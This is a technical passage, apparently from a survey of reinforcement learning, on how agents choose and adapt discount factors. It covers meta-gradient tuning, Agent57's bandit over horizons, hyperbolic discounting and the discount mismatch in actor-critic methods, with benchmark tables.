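| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Adjusting γ raised the median in all four columns, while adjusting λ alone made little difference. Without meta-gradients, raising the fixed discount from 0.99 to 0.995 increased the human-starts median from 144.4% to 211.9%, about three quarters of the improvement from adjusting γ. In the idle-starts column for 0.995, adjusting γ added only 18 points.

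Even with a badly chosen γ′ of 0.99, the agents that adjusted γ had median scores of 233.2% and 280.9% on the two tests, compared with 211.9% and 257.1% for the best fixed γ. So adjusting γ did more than find one good value for all 57 games. It may have helped by changing γ over time, as a schedule does, or by settling on different values in different games, since Defazio and Graepel had found that the best discount differs considerably between games. We can't tell from the medians which explanation is right.

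People still chose γ′. Xu and colleagues first trained agents with four fixed discounts, specifically to find a good value for the outer objective.

| Fixed γ | Human starts | Idle starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
| 0.995 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| 0.998 | 208.5% | 210.7% |
| 0.999 | 114.9% | 153.0% |

This search finds the discount that works best for training, which is not necessarily the one that best represents success at the game. The reported scores are undiscounted, while γ′ = 0.995 has a half-life of only about nine seconds of play. A γ′ closer to 1 would match the score better but make the outer test noisier, because the test would depend on more distant rewards. Xu and colleagues ask only that γ′ be a good proxy for the true objective. They add that it could extend beyond the original problem, across many episodes.

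The extra calculation increased computing by about 35%, much less than training separate agents at several discounts would. The agents needed no additional play. The program used one batch of experience for the update and another for the test, then swapped them.

### γ as an input to the network

When γ changes, the value function becomes outdated. In a state that leads to a reward of 1 at every step, the correct value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995. If γ rises between these values, the network's estimate will be far too low until further training corrects it, and the policy learns from the wrong estimate in the meantime.

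Xu and colleagues gave γ to the value and policy networks as an extra input, encoded as 16 numbers, so that the networks could learn how values and good actions vary with γ and adapt at once when it changed. Without this input, the median human-starts score with γ′ = 0.995 fell from 267.9% to 183%, below the 211.9% of the agent with a fixed γ.

A later attempt to reproduce the result found a much smaller effect. Zahavy, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the system with different software in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020). Their agent scored a median of 243% with a fixed γ, 240% when it adjusted γ without the extra input, and 280.6% when it adjusted both γ and λ with the input. The input seems to help when the program adjusts only these settings, but the drop to 183% may have depended on details of the original system.

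Receiving γ as an input at every step also matters for the agent's horizon. If someone changed γ after training, the network might play differently, and the difference would show how much its choices depend on γ.

### Judging by the wrong value function

An actor-critic program usually bootstraps when it estimates an action's return. For the outer objective, the one-step estimate should be

r + γ′ V(s′),

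where V is the value function for γ′. But the program has trained its value function with γ, and the usual method simply uses that one.

Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, showed that using values computed with γ in the outer test can keep an agent short-sighted. In the A/B example, the state after choosing B has a value of 2γ², because the reward of 2 is then two steps away. At γ = 0.7 this is 0.98. The outer test multiplies it by γ′ = 0.99 and gets 0.97, which is less than the reward of 1 for choosing A. The correct figure, using γ′ throughout, is 1.94. The error makes the derivative for γ about −0.005 instead of +0.17, so γ drifts down instead of rising.

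Starting at 0.72 would have been enough to avoid this, because the faulty test favours B whenever γ is above about 0.711. Below that value, the test depends so heavily on the short inner horizon that it approves of keeping it. (An agent that judged changes to its own horizon by its current horizon could get stuck in the same way.)

Bonnet and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a second output to the value network. They trained this output with γ′ and used it only for the outer test. They kept its training from changing the layers it shares with the original value function, so the inner learning stayed the same.

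They tested the fix on Discounting Chain, a toy task designed so that different horizons favour different first actions. The inner discount started at 0.95, too low for the best policy, and γ′ was 1. They supplied the true value functions, so using the wrong discount was the only flaw in the test. Across ten random seeds, agents with the separate value function raised γ and solved the task, while agents with the usual outer test failed to raise it and settled on the short-sighted policy.

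The result was the same for *bootstrapped meta-gradients*, a newer method in which the program runs some further updates and then adjusts the settings so that the agent would have got closer to where those updates led. Rescaling the estimates to average zero didn't help either, because it removes a constant error from the whole batch but the remaining errors still favour actions with early rewards.

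Leaving out the separate value function did less harm in the video game Snake, in which a snake collects fruit on a grid and grows longer with each one. The inner discount γ started at 0.8, and γ′ was again 1. Agents with and without the separate value function both reached the maximum return, but γ rose faster in the agents that had it.

One likely reason for the difference is how soon each test bootstrapped. In Discounting Chain, the program relied on the value function after a single step, while in Snake it first used up to five steps of actual rewards. The 2018 Atari agents used up to 20, so the bias was probably weaker there, although it would still affect rewards further away. Bonnet and colleagues note that the best meta-gradient agent at the time scored below human level on Bowling, Solaris and Skiing, where rewards come late. They suggest that the bias may contribute to these low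 scores but did not test this.

### Looking more than one update ahead

Even with a correct value function, the test is still short-sighted, because with μ = 0 it measures only how γ affects the next update. A higher γ might make the next few updates noisier but improve performance after several hundred, and the test would miss that improvement. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that most work on adjusting settings within a single training run considers only the next update.

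In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of differentiating through more updates. The program makes n updates with the same settings, tests the resulting policy, and differentiates through all n updates. It then keeps the first update and discards the others, so that only the quality of the meta-gradient changes.

The first experiment used the signal-and-noise task and averaged 256 estimates of the meta-gradient at every step, which removes nearly all of the random error. With this averaging, looking 5 or 10 updates ahead moved the discounts to good values faster than looking one update ahead.

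A normal program has only one noisy estimate at a time, and each extra update adds more noise. Differentiating through several updates multiplies the large matrices that the trace approximation leaves out, and their product can grow very quickly. The table below shows results for Snake on a larger board, where the maximum return is 143. The "mixed" rows combine estimates from every number of updates up to n. The noise column gives the standard deviation of the meta-gradient relative to its value when looking only one update ahead.

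| Updates looked ahead | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 3, mixed | 115 | 1.7 |
| 5, mixed | 113 | 2.6 |

Looking three updates ahead gave the best average result among the unmixed versions, and looking ten ahead was hardly better than looking one ahead. Each average covers only three seeds, and the returns from looking one ahead varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28. The program also adjusted λ and two other settings, but the final return followed the changes in γ most closely.

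This is the same trade-off that made a lower γ useful. The mixed version also handles it with a discount, κ, which is between 0 and 1. The estimate from each additional update counts κ times as much as the one before, and the researchers set κ so that 1/(1−κ) = n. For n = 3, the estimates from one, two and three updates get weights of 47%, 32% and 21%.

The outer objective therefore has two horizons, both set by the designers. One is measured in steps of play and depends on γ′, and the other is measured in updates and depends on n and κ. In this version of Snake, γ′ was 0.99, the same as the starting value of γ. The program could still improve on the fixed settings because γ can rise above γ′, as in the A/B example.

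### Adjusting many settings at once

Zahavy and colleagues extended the method to every differentiable setting of the IMPALA objective. Besides γ and λ, these include the weights on the parts of the objective and a correction for slightly outdated experience. Their main agent, STACX, has two extra pairs of policy and value outputs, each with its own γ. The extra outputs never choose actions in the game, but are included because training them improves the layers that all the outputs share.

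On the 57 Atari games, STACX raised the median score from 243% to 364% after 200 million frames, averaged over three seeds. Adjusting γ alone, without the extra input, left the score at 240%, so little of this gain can have come from that adjustment. On simulated control tasks where the agent received measurements such as joint positions, a version of STACX without the extra outputs raised the average score from 217 to 389.

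Zahavy and colleagues fixed the outer discount at 0.995 for Atari and 0.99 for the control tasks. In James Bond, the game they describe in detail, the main γ settled at the outer value, while the γ of each extra output often changed and fell lower. They saw this pattern in other games too. The outer objective in STACX also includes a term that measures how well the value function predicts returns discounted at 0.995, which is probably why the main γ settled there. The A/B example has no such term, so its γ keeps rising.

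STACX also remained sensitive to γ′. When Zahavy and colleagues varied it on five games, the agent did better than an IMPALA agent with the same fixed discount in 72% of cases. But in James Bond and Chopper Command, a lower value reduced both agents' scores. Zahavy and colleagues leave reducing this dependence on the outer settings to future work. They also warn that a setting changing during training does not prove that the change helped.

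Even some inner settings cannot be tuned with meta-gradients. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022), a survey of automatic tuning, notes that meta-gradients cannot tune settings that have no derivative, such as the choice of optimiser. The number of steps before bootstrapping, which BBF changes on a schedule, has no derivative either because it must be a whole number, which is one reason to adjust λ instead. The Atari agent Agent57 picks its discounts from a fixed list by score, which needs no derivative.

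### Learned objectives and update rules

A more ambitious method uses meta-gradients to learn the whole formula for the inner update's target. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020), a second neural network takes a stretch of play as input and outputs the target for the value function and policy, replacing the usual sum of discounted rewards. The method, called FRODO, trains the second network by looking five updates ahead.

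In a small game called Catch, a long outer horizon made up for a short inner one. The agent moves a paddle to catch a pellet falling down a grid. Each inner update used only three steps of play, too few to connect most moves with the catch, while the outer objective used the return from the whole episode. FRODO learned to play perfectly, which is impossible for an agent that looks only three steps ahead. Its second network had learned to bootstrap from the value estimate at the end of the three steps.

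On Atari, removing the discounted sum from the inner update did not remove γ. The outer objective was a standard return with a discount from the designers, and the second network received discounts among its inputs. The designers also added a penalty when the learned targets failed to satisfy

G = r + γG′,

where G is the target for one step and G′ is the target for the next. This is the Bellman equation again, and it encourages the network to produce something like a discounted return. In tests on eight games, a moderate penalty greatly improved learning, while a penalty ten times as strong made it worse. Over 16 billion frames, FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first and then overtook it. Its targets differed substantially from the standard ones in every game tested except Pong.

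FRODO learns a new objective for each agent while that agent trains. Other methods learn an update rule once and then reuse it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a rule learned entirely on toy tasks, and agents that used it played Atari games reasonably well. This rule, too, came to include a form of bootstrapping.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) published a successor in *Nature*, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They found that their learned rule makes agents predict things that ordinary value functions do not, including upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's own choices will soon be. The predictions cover events on "moderate time-scales". Nobody set this horizon directly; it emerged from the search for a good rule, and it need not match the horizon of the measure that guided the search.

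Reusing a rule also means that one person sets the outer horizon and another trains the agent. A rule that researchers selected on tasks with early rewards may suit such tasks in ways that are hard to see in a network's weights, and a later user cannot correct this just by changing γ. Meta-gradients are only one way to find a rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) lists evolutionary search and asking a language model to propose algorithms as code, and notes that few studies have compared such methods directly. All these methods require researchers to choose a measure of success for comparing candidate rules, and that measure determines how much later rewards count.

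## Agent57: choosing among discount factors by score

Meta-gradients require a differentiable update rule and an outer discount for judging the result. A cruder method, which requires neither, is to train policies for several discounts, play whole games with them, and favour the ones that score best. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Agent57*, the first agent to score above a human tester on all 57 Atari games.

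### Thirty-two policies in one agent

Agent57 learns 32 policies for each game. Each policy has its own discount factor, γ, and its own weight, β, on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The program calculates this bonus itself and trains each policy to maximise the game's reward plus β times the bonus. The discount factors run from 0.99 to 0.9999, which at 15 decisions a second gives effective horizons from about 7 seconds to 11 minutes. The weights run from 0 to 0.3.

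Agent57's designers gave the longest horizons to the policies that put the least weight on the exploration bonus. Game rewards can be rare and delayed, while the bonus arrives so often that a policy can pursue it with a short horizon.

All 32 policies share the same two neural networks, which take the policy's number as an input, much as the networks in the meta-gradient agents took γ. For each joystick move, one network estimates the value of the game's rewards and the other estimates the value of the bonuses, both under that policy's discount. The program then multiplies the bonus estimate by that policy's β and adds it to the reward estimate.

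### How the bandit works

At the start of each episode, the program must select which policy will play. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but trying them all equally wastes money on bad ones.

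In Agent57, the machines are the 32 policies and the payout is the undiscounted game score for the episode. The bandit gives each policy a rating of

average score + 1/√N,

where N is the number of times that policy has played recently. The second term is larger for policies that have played less, whose averages are less certain. Suppose policy A has played 25 recent episodes with an average of 10.0, and policy B has played 4 with an average of 9.8. Their ratings are 10.2 and 10.3, so B plays next. If B then scores 9.3, its rating drops to about 10.15 and the bandit returns to A.

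"Recently" means within a *sliding window* of the last 160 episodes. The window excludes older scores because the networks keep changing, which makes a policy's early scores a poor guide to how well it would play now.

The bandit follows the ratings half the time and otherwise picks a policy at random. Most of the exploration probably comes from the random choices, because Atari scores can reach hundreds of thousands, while 1/√N is at most 1 for a policy that has played recently. Agent57 plays 256 copies of the game at once, each with its own bandit. Its performance is measured on a separate copy, using the policy with the highest average.

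The bandit maximizes the score that researchers report, so the outer objective here has γ_eval = 1. Because it uses complete episodes, a value function with the wrong discount cannot bias the comparison the way it did in Discounting Chain. However, the bandit gets only one noisy number per episode and can choose only from the designers' list of discounts. It also favours the policy that scores best now, which may not be the one whose experience would most improve the networks.

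### The bandit without the exploration bonus

Agent57 contains several improvements, so its overall score is weak evidence about the effect of choosing the discount. Badia and colleagues therefore added the bandit to R2D2, an earlier deep Q-learning agent with a memory and no novelty bonus. In this version, the policies differed only in their discounts. The fairest comparison is with a version of R2D2 that used Agent57's learning rule and a single discount. As before, 0% is random play and 100% is the human tester's score.

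| | Original R2D2 | R2D2 with Agent57's learning rule | The same, with the bandit | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human tester | 52 | 52 | 54 | 57 |
| Median score | 1,936% | 1,458% | 2,358% | 1,933% |
| Score at the 5th percentile of games | 50% | 48% | 93% | 117% |

With the bandit, R2D2 had a higher median than Agent57. It scored below the human tester on only three games, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward. A better choice of horizon doesn't help an agent that never finds the reward, so these games needed the bonus.

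However, the test had the network learn values for many discounts and also had the bandit choose among them, so some of the gain may have come from the first change alone.

### Which games favoured a long horizon

Skiing is the clearest case. The player has to pass through every gate on a slope as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The only reward comes at the end. If the penalty for a missed gate arrives a minute later, it keeps 7% of its weight at γ = 0.997 and 91% at γ = 0.9999.

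Agent57's bandit settled on a high discount factor in Skiing soon after the agent began to learn. The agent still needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play, to beat the human tester's score. Badia and colleagues attribute this to the noisy returns that come with a high discount factor. The agent had beaten the tester's score on 51 of the other games within 5 billion frames.

Fixing γ at 0.9999 made R2D2's learning very unstable across the full set of games. With this setting, R2D2 averaged −4,596 in Skiing, close to the human score of −4,337. (Badia and colleagues write that it beat the human score, but the average they report is slightly below it.) In Solaris it scored 14,815, while R2D2 with the bandit scored 67,306.

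In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, the best-scoring policy changed during training, from one with a low discount factor and a large bonus to one with a higher discount factor and a smaller bonus. This shift resembles the schedules that François-Lavet and colleagues wrote by hand. In Hero, a low discount factor with a large bonus generally did best throughout training.

Agent57 pairs each discount factor with an exploration bonus, so these choices do not show how much the horizon mattered. In Hero, the bandit may have picked a policy for its exploration bonus rather than its short horizon.

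### A faster successor

MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), reached the same milestone in 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. It has 16 policies with discounts from 0.97 to 0.9997. Each policy has its own set of outputs at the end of a shared network, so the network no longer needs the policy's number as an input.

Agent57 used each episode to train only the policy that played it. MEME trains all 16 policies on every episode, with half of the weight on the policy that played and the other half spread evenly over all 16. An episode played with a short horizon can therefore improve the estimates for a long horizon.

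Values at γ = 0.9997 can be a hundred times as large as values at γ = 0.97, so when the policies are trained together, errors in the long-horizon values could outweigh the others. To correct for this, MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size.

MEME's bandit replaces the sliding window with a discount that gives older scores less and less weight. Kapturowski and colleagues found that the bandit's settings did not matter much. They suggest this may be because every policy is trained on all the data. If so, a poor choice of discount factor for one episode does less harm, because the other policies still learn from that episode.

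The speed-up is not mainly evidence about discounts, because the largest drop in performance in MEME's tests came from removing a change to how the network bootstraps, together with the safeguard that kept that change stable. MEME also had a lower median score, 1,185% after a billion frames against Agent57's 1,933% after 90 billion.

### Combining discounts into a hyperbolic one

Agent57 and MEME learn many discounts but use one at a time. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* combines them. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward t steps away has a weight of

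1/(1 + kt),

where k sets how steeply the weight falls. At k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

This rule can reverse a preference as time passes. At k = 1, option A, which pays 1 immediately, is worth 1, and option B, which pays 2 after three steps, is worth 2/4 = 0.5, so A is better. If both are ten steps further away, A is worth 1/11 ≈ 0.09 and B is worth 2/14 ≈ 0.14, so B is better. With a single γ, the extra delay multiplies both values by γ¹⁰, which cannot change their order.

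Like an ordinary discount, the hyperbolic rule can account for the chance that an episode ends early, but it suits an agent that doesn't know that chance. Surviving for a while is evidence that the risk is low, so each later step should add less discounting. For one probability distribution over the possible risks, the result is exactly the hyperbolic rule.

Hyperbolic values don't satisfy the usual Bellman equation, because the discount from one step to the next keeps changing. The paper gets around this with the identity

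∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + kt).

At k = 1, the hyperbolic weight is the average of γᵗ over all discounts γ between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is therefore the average of the ordinary values over the same discounts. A program can approximate it by learning ordinary values for several discounts by bootstrapping, then taking a weighted sum. The Atari version learned ten such values, each with its own small output layer on a shared network.

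### Was it the hyperbolic rule or the extra horizons?

The hyperbolic agent, built on Rainbow, beat the original on 14 of 19 Atari games. To find out why, the researchers trained another version that learned the same ten values but chose its actions using only the largest discount, 0.99. They found no significant difference between the two versions, so they credit the gain to learning several horizons together. The extra predictions probably help the shared layers learn useful features, even when most of them aren't used to choose actions.

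Across 60 games, with three runs per game, the agent that learned ten values and acted on one scored higher than Rainbow on 39 and lower on 18. It scored 64,985 in Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,792, but 889 in Private Eye, compared with Rainbow's 21,591. Atari is a weak test of the hyperbolic rule because the games lack the unknown and varying risk that would justify it.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines value estimates learned with different discount factors. It points out that a meta-gradient agent still uses only one discount factor at a time.

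### Keeping to the first plan

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) argue that the 2019 agent applies the hyperbolic rule incorrectly. The agent restarts the discounting at every step, so if it plans to take B in ten steps, it will switch to A when it gets there. The resulting behaviour is not optimal for any one objective.

Their agent keeps the preferences it had at the start of the episode. After t steps, it multiplies the original weight on each discount's value by γᵗ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the discounts are 0.9 and 0.99 and start with equal weights, 0.99 has 72% of the weight after 10 steps and 99% after 50. The agent becomes more patient as the episode goes on, and it needs the time step as an input to compute the weights.

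The next table compares this agent with four others on 50 Atari games after 40 million frames of training, with three runs per game.

| Compared with | Games on which the new agent did better | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic weights that restart at every step | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same, with the time step as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten discounts learned, only the largest used to act | 36 | 17.0% |
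| A single discount of 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

The second row suggests that much of the improvement over the 2019 method came from knowing the time step, but keeping to the first plan still helped. So the hyperbolic rule may be useful in Atari after all. The comparison with the two agents that act on a single discount is weaker evidence, because neither received the time step.

These results give less support to learning several horizons for its own sake. The agent that learned ten discount factors and acted on the largest beat the single-discount agent on only 30 of 50 games, with a median gain of 9.6%. Its largest discount factor was close to 0.999, so some of that gain may come from acting with a longer horizon.

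### Patience and caution can look alike

Moghimi and colleagues also let the agent care about risk. An ordinary agent maximises its average return, while a *risk measure* scores the whole range of possible returns and can penalise uncertain ones. In their example, an agent chooses one of six targets at increasing distances. The payoffs, in order of distance, are

- 40 or 0,
- 70 or 0,
- 40 or 10,
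- 20 for certain,
- 70 or 20,
- 40 or 30,

with equal chances wherever there are two. The best choice depends on both the discount and the attitude to risk.

| Attitude to risk | Best target at γ = 0.8 | Best target with hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average | 2nd | 1st |
| Moderately cautious | 3rd | 5th |
| Very cautious | 4th | 6th |

Hyperbolic discounting moves the first agent to a nearer target and the two cautious agents to farther ones. Under the hyperbolic rule, the first step of delay halves a reward's value and the tenth removes only about 9% of what remains, whereas γ = 0.8 removes 20% at each step. The cautious agents have already ruled out the risky targets nearby, so the smaller discount on later steps matters more to them.

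This makes it harder to infer an agent's own horizon from its choices. Of two agents with γ = 0.8, one may walk past three targets to reach the fourth while the other stops at the second because it is more risk-averse. The first looks more patient, but both have the same discount factor. A test would have to vary the delay and the uncertainty separately.

The Atari agents in this work all maximised their average return. The group tested risk measures on a simulated investor saving for two goals, one halfway through and one at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much, hyperbolic discounting made an investor who ignored risk much more likely to buy the earlier one. The effect was smaller for cautious investors, who tended to secure a goal as soon as they could.

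### Switching horizons without retraining

Each of these agents uses one network to estimate values for many horizons, and a separate setting determines which estimates affect the next move. That setting is an input to the network in Agent57, a choice among the network's outputs in MEME, and a set of weights that changes with time in the 2026 agent. The network's trained parameters alone therefore do not determine how far ahead the agent looks.

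A researcher could change the selected discount after training and see whether the agent plays differently, as with the meta-gradient agents that took γ as an input. R2D2 with the bandit would suit this test better than Agent57, because selecting another policy in Agent57 can also change the bonus. Even if the play changed, the agent might act on a shorter horizon than the discount implies, because a network can learn values poorly at γ = 0.9999.

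The bandit selects a horizon only for the score it produces, and switches when another scores higher. But the bandit is a few lines of code outside the network, so its behaviour does not show whether a trained network could have a horizon as a goal.

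## Actor-critic methods: training with one discount and scoring with another

Agent57 chooses among many discounts, but each of its policies trains with only one. Actor-critic methods often use two, one for the *actor* (the policy) and one for the *critic* (the value function). The actor chooses actions, the critic estimates the return that follows each one, and training makes the better actions more likely. In theory, both should use the same discount. In most software, the critic uses a discount of about 0.99, the actor's update omits a factor that the theory requires, and researchers score the policy without discounting.

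### Where the missing factor comes from

Suppose the designer wants to maximise J, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Let θ be the actor's weights and π(a|s) the probability that it takes action a in state s. The environment's behaviour doesn't depend on θ, so changing θ makes an episode more or less likely only through the probabilities of its actions. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

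∇J = E[ (Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)) × (Σₖ γᵏrₖ) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ and E is the average over episodes. An action cannot change earlier rewards, and the products that pair an action with an earlier reward average out to zero. For the action at step t, that leaves

γᵗrₜ + γᵗ⁺¹rₜ₊₁ + … = γᵗ (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + …).

The expected value of the bracket is Q(sₜ, aₜ), the return counted from step t, which the critic estimates. So

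∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

This formula, the *discounted policy gradient*, discounts twice. Inside Q, a reward counts less the longer it comes after the action. The factor γᵗ in front makes the action itself count less the later it comes in the episode. Most implementations keep the discount inside Q and drop γᵗ. (At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, there is nothing to drop.)

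Programmers have a practical reason to drop the factor γ^t from the policy gradient. Simulated robot tasks often last 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the exact formula puts 63% of its weight on the first 100 steps, and an action at step 500 gets 0.7% of the weight of the first action. Most of the episode therefore gets almost no training, even if the score counts all 1,000 steps equally.

### An update that climbs no hill

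Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the update without γᵗ is the gradient of some other objective. In their counterexample, an episode lasts at most two steps. In the first state, the right action leads to the second state and the wrong one ends the episode. In the second state, the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. The actor has a separate weight for each state and picks the right action with probability p₁ in the first state and p₂ in the second.

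The discounted return is γp₁p₂. When both probabilities are 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the exact gradient is 0.1125 for each weight. The usual update is 0.1125 for the first weight and 0.125 for the second, because it doesn't multiply the second by γ. Either update raises both weights, so either leads to the best policy here.

If the usual update were a gradient, there would be a landscape whose slope it gave at every point, and the total climb between two points would be the same by every route. Take the route from both probabilities near 0 to both near 1. A small rise in p₁ brings a climb of γp₂ times that rise, and a small rise in p₂ brings a climb of p₁ times that rise. Raising p₁ first and then p₂ gives a total climb of 1. Raising p₂ first gives γ. No landscape allows that unless γ = 1. (Nota and Thomas prove the point with second derivatives, which for a real gradient are the same in either order.)

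An update that is not a gradient is not necessarily harmful, but the next example is worse. A single weight controls the actor in every state, so the actor always chooses action 1 with the same probability. The critic's discount is 0.

| | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
| Always action 2 | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

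Action 1 is better both for an agent that counts only the first reward and for one that counts every reward. But the usual update adds up the action's effect on the immediate reward at every step. Compared with action 2, action 1 earns 2 more in the first state and 4 less in the second, and by the third step the reward no longer depends on the action. The update therefore pushes the actor towards action 2, and in the limit the actor reaches the worst possible policy under both objectives. With longer episodes, the same can happen at γ = 0.99 or higher.

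The problem comes from the shared weight, and neural networks routinely share weights between states. When every state has its own weights, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the usual update still reaches the best policy under standard conditions. It is sometimes faster than the exact update, depending on how each distributes its emphasis across states. If the exact update splits its emphasis 90:10 between two states and the usual update splits it 60:40, the usual update's remaining error is eventually 12.5% smaller for the same step size. For networks, Wang and colleagues show that the gap between the two updates shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1.

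Nota and Thomas also checked eight algorithms from a popular software library, including PPO and TD3. All eight left out γᵗ, and only one of the eight corresponding papers mentions the omission. Two of the papers contain false statements about which gradient their algorithm follows. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas limit their proof to the plain update averaged over whole episodes. PPO, for example, instead improves a temporary objective on each batch of data, and that objective does have a gradient. The proof also shows only that the plain update *can* fail to be a gradient, not that it fails in every task. They write that it is still an open question why the usual update works so well in practice.

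### If the real goal has no discount

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) splits that question into two cases, depending on the designer's real goal. If the goal is to maximize the undiscounted score, γᵗ should equal 1, so the actor's update correctly omits it. The critic then departs from theory, because it should also use γ = 1.

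In experiments that trained PPO on six simulated robots, with critic discounts from 0.95 to 1 and 30 runs per setting, the best discount was always below 1. A discount below 1 also did better with a critic that bootstraps after one step, which suggests that noise reduction is not the only reason. PPO's usual critic learns from long sums of rewards, and a lower discount shrinks the random part of those sums, but one-step bootstrapping leaves much less noise to shrink.

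They then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next from each state, since averaging over more samples should reduce noise further. At a discount of 0.99, the extra samples mostly helped or did no harm, but at a discount of 1 they made performance significantly worse on four of the six robots. The critic had not trained on those extra states, so it was probably generalising badly to them.

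The most informative experiment replaced the discount with a cut-off. The critic predicted the undiscounted sum of the next H rewards, with H between 16 and 1,024. An H below 1,024 usually worked best. But when the network learned all 1,024 horizons at once using shared layers, and the actor used only one of them, the longest horizon was almost always among the best.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a short horizon helps partly because the features it needs are easier to learn. When the shared layers had to serve every horizon, a short one had no such advantage. They describe the critic's discount as a trade-off between bias, variance and *representation*, meaning the features that the network's lower layers compute. A small calculation with 100 states in a row and 30 random features also supports this. The best possible fit to the true values generally got worse as γ rose, even without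 noise. Petrik and Scherrer blamed this kind of approximation error in Tetris. The evidence is fairly good, but these versions of PPO left out its usual method of averaging over several horizons, so the size of the effect may differ in standard software.

### If the real goal is discounted

Zhang and colleagues compared the exact update, which includes γᵗ, with the usual update, which omits it, on 12 tasks made from two robots and six discounts between 0.9 and 0.995. The usual update did better on eight of them, even though the comparison used discounted return, on which the exact update should do better.

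Their explanation starts by splitting the usual update into two parts:

Q ∇log π = γᵗ Q ∇log π + (1 − γᵗ) Q ∇log π.

The first part is the exact update. The second gives most of its weight to steps late in the episode, and they treat it as an *auxiliary task*, which is extra training that improves a network's features without being the goal. To test this, they built a network with two policies that shared lower layers. One policy played and learned only from the first part. The other learned from the second part and never acted, so it could help only through the shared layers. This version improved on the exact update in all eight tasks and roughly matched the usual update in five of them.

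Then they made the late part of the episode misleading by flipping the sign of every reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens at about step 300 when γ = 0.99. What the robot did after that hardly affected its discounted return. The exact update and the two-policy version now beat the usual update by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks, even though the actor was given the time step and could in principle have learned to behave differently before and after the change.

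Dropping γᵗ therefore relies on the agent learning the same things from late steps as from early ones. This holds in ordinary robot tasks, where running at step 800 is much like running at step 8. The result also depends on how episodes are scored. If the same 1,000-step episodes were scored without a discount, the 700 steps after the flip would matter most, and the exact update would have given them little weight.

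### A family of objectives between two discounts

Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, connect a low discount γ to a higher one, γ′, with an exact formula:

V_γ′(s₀) = V_γ(s₀) + E[ Σₜ (γ′ − γ) γ′ᵗ⁻¹ V_γ(sₜ) ], for t = 1, 2, 3, ….

The long-horizon value of a state, V_γ′, is its short-horizon value, V_γ, plus a weighted sum of the short-horizon values of the states that follow. A program can estimate V_γ′ in stages, starting with V_γ, treating those values as rewards to compute a first correction, and repeating. Each correction brings the estimate closer to V_γ′ but tends to add noise.

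With a reward of 1 at every step, γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.999, the starting value is 100 and the target is 1,000. One correction raises the value to 190, two to 271 and ten to 686. The number of corrections therefore also controls the horizon, and each setting defines an objective between those of the two discounts.

When γ′ = 1, the left-hand side of the formula is the undiscounted score. A change in the actor can raise this score either by raising the short-horizon values of the states it visits or by leading it to better states. The usual update is exactly the first of these effects, provided that episodes end in a terminal state. In the example with the +100, it counts the −2 in the second state but ignores how accepting the −2 leads to the state that pays 100. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) similarly treats the usual update as a biased approximation to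 the undiscounted gradient.

Raising PPO's discount from 0.99 to 0.999 generally worsened its performance on simulated robots scored without a discount over 1,000 steps, while blending in 1% of the once-corrected estimate generally improved it over five seeds. The improvement depended on tuning that percentage carefully, so the method of Tang and colleagues still has a sensitive setting, though it appears more useful to adjust than the discount.

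### Changing the rewards instead of the discount

Another way to close the gap is to keep the low discount and alter the rewards. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) proves that suitable rewards always exist for tasks of limited length. One construction takes the reward in each state and adds (1−γ) times the undiscounted return that the best policy could collect from the next state onward.

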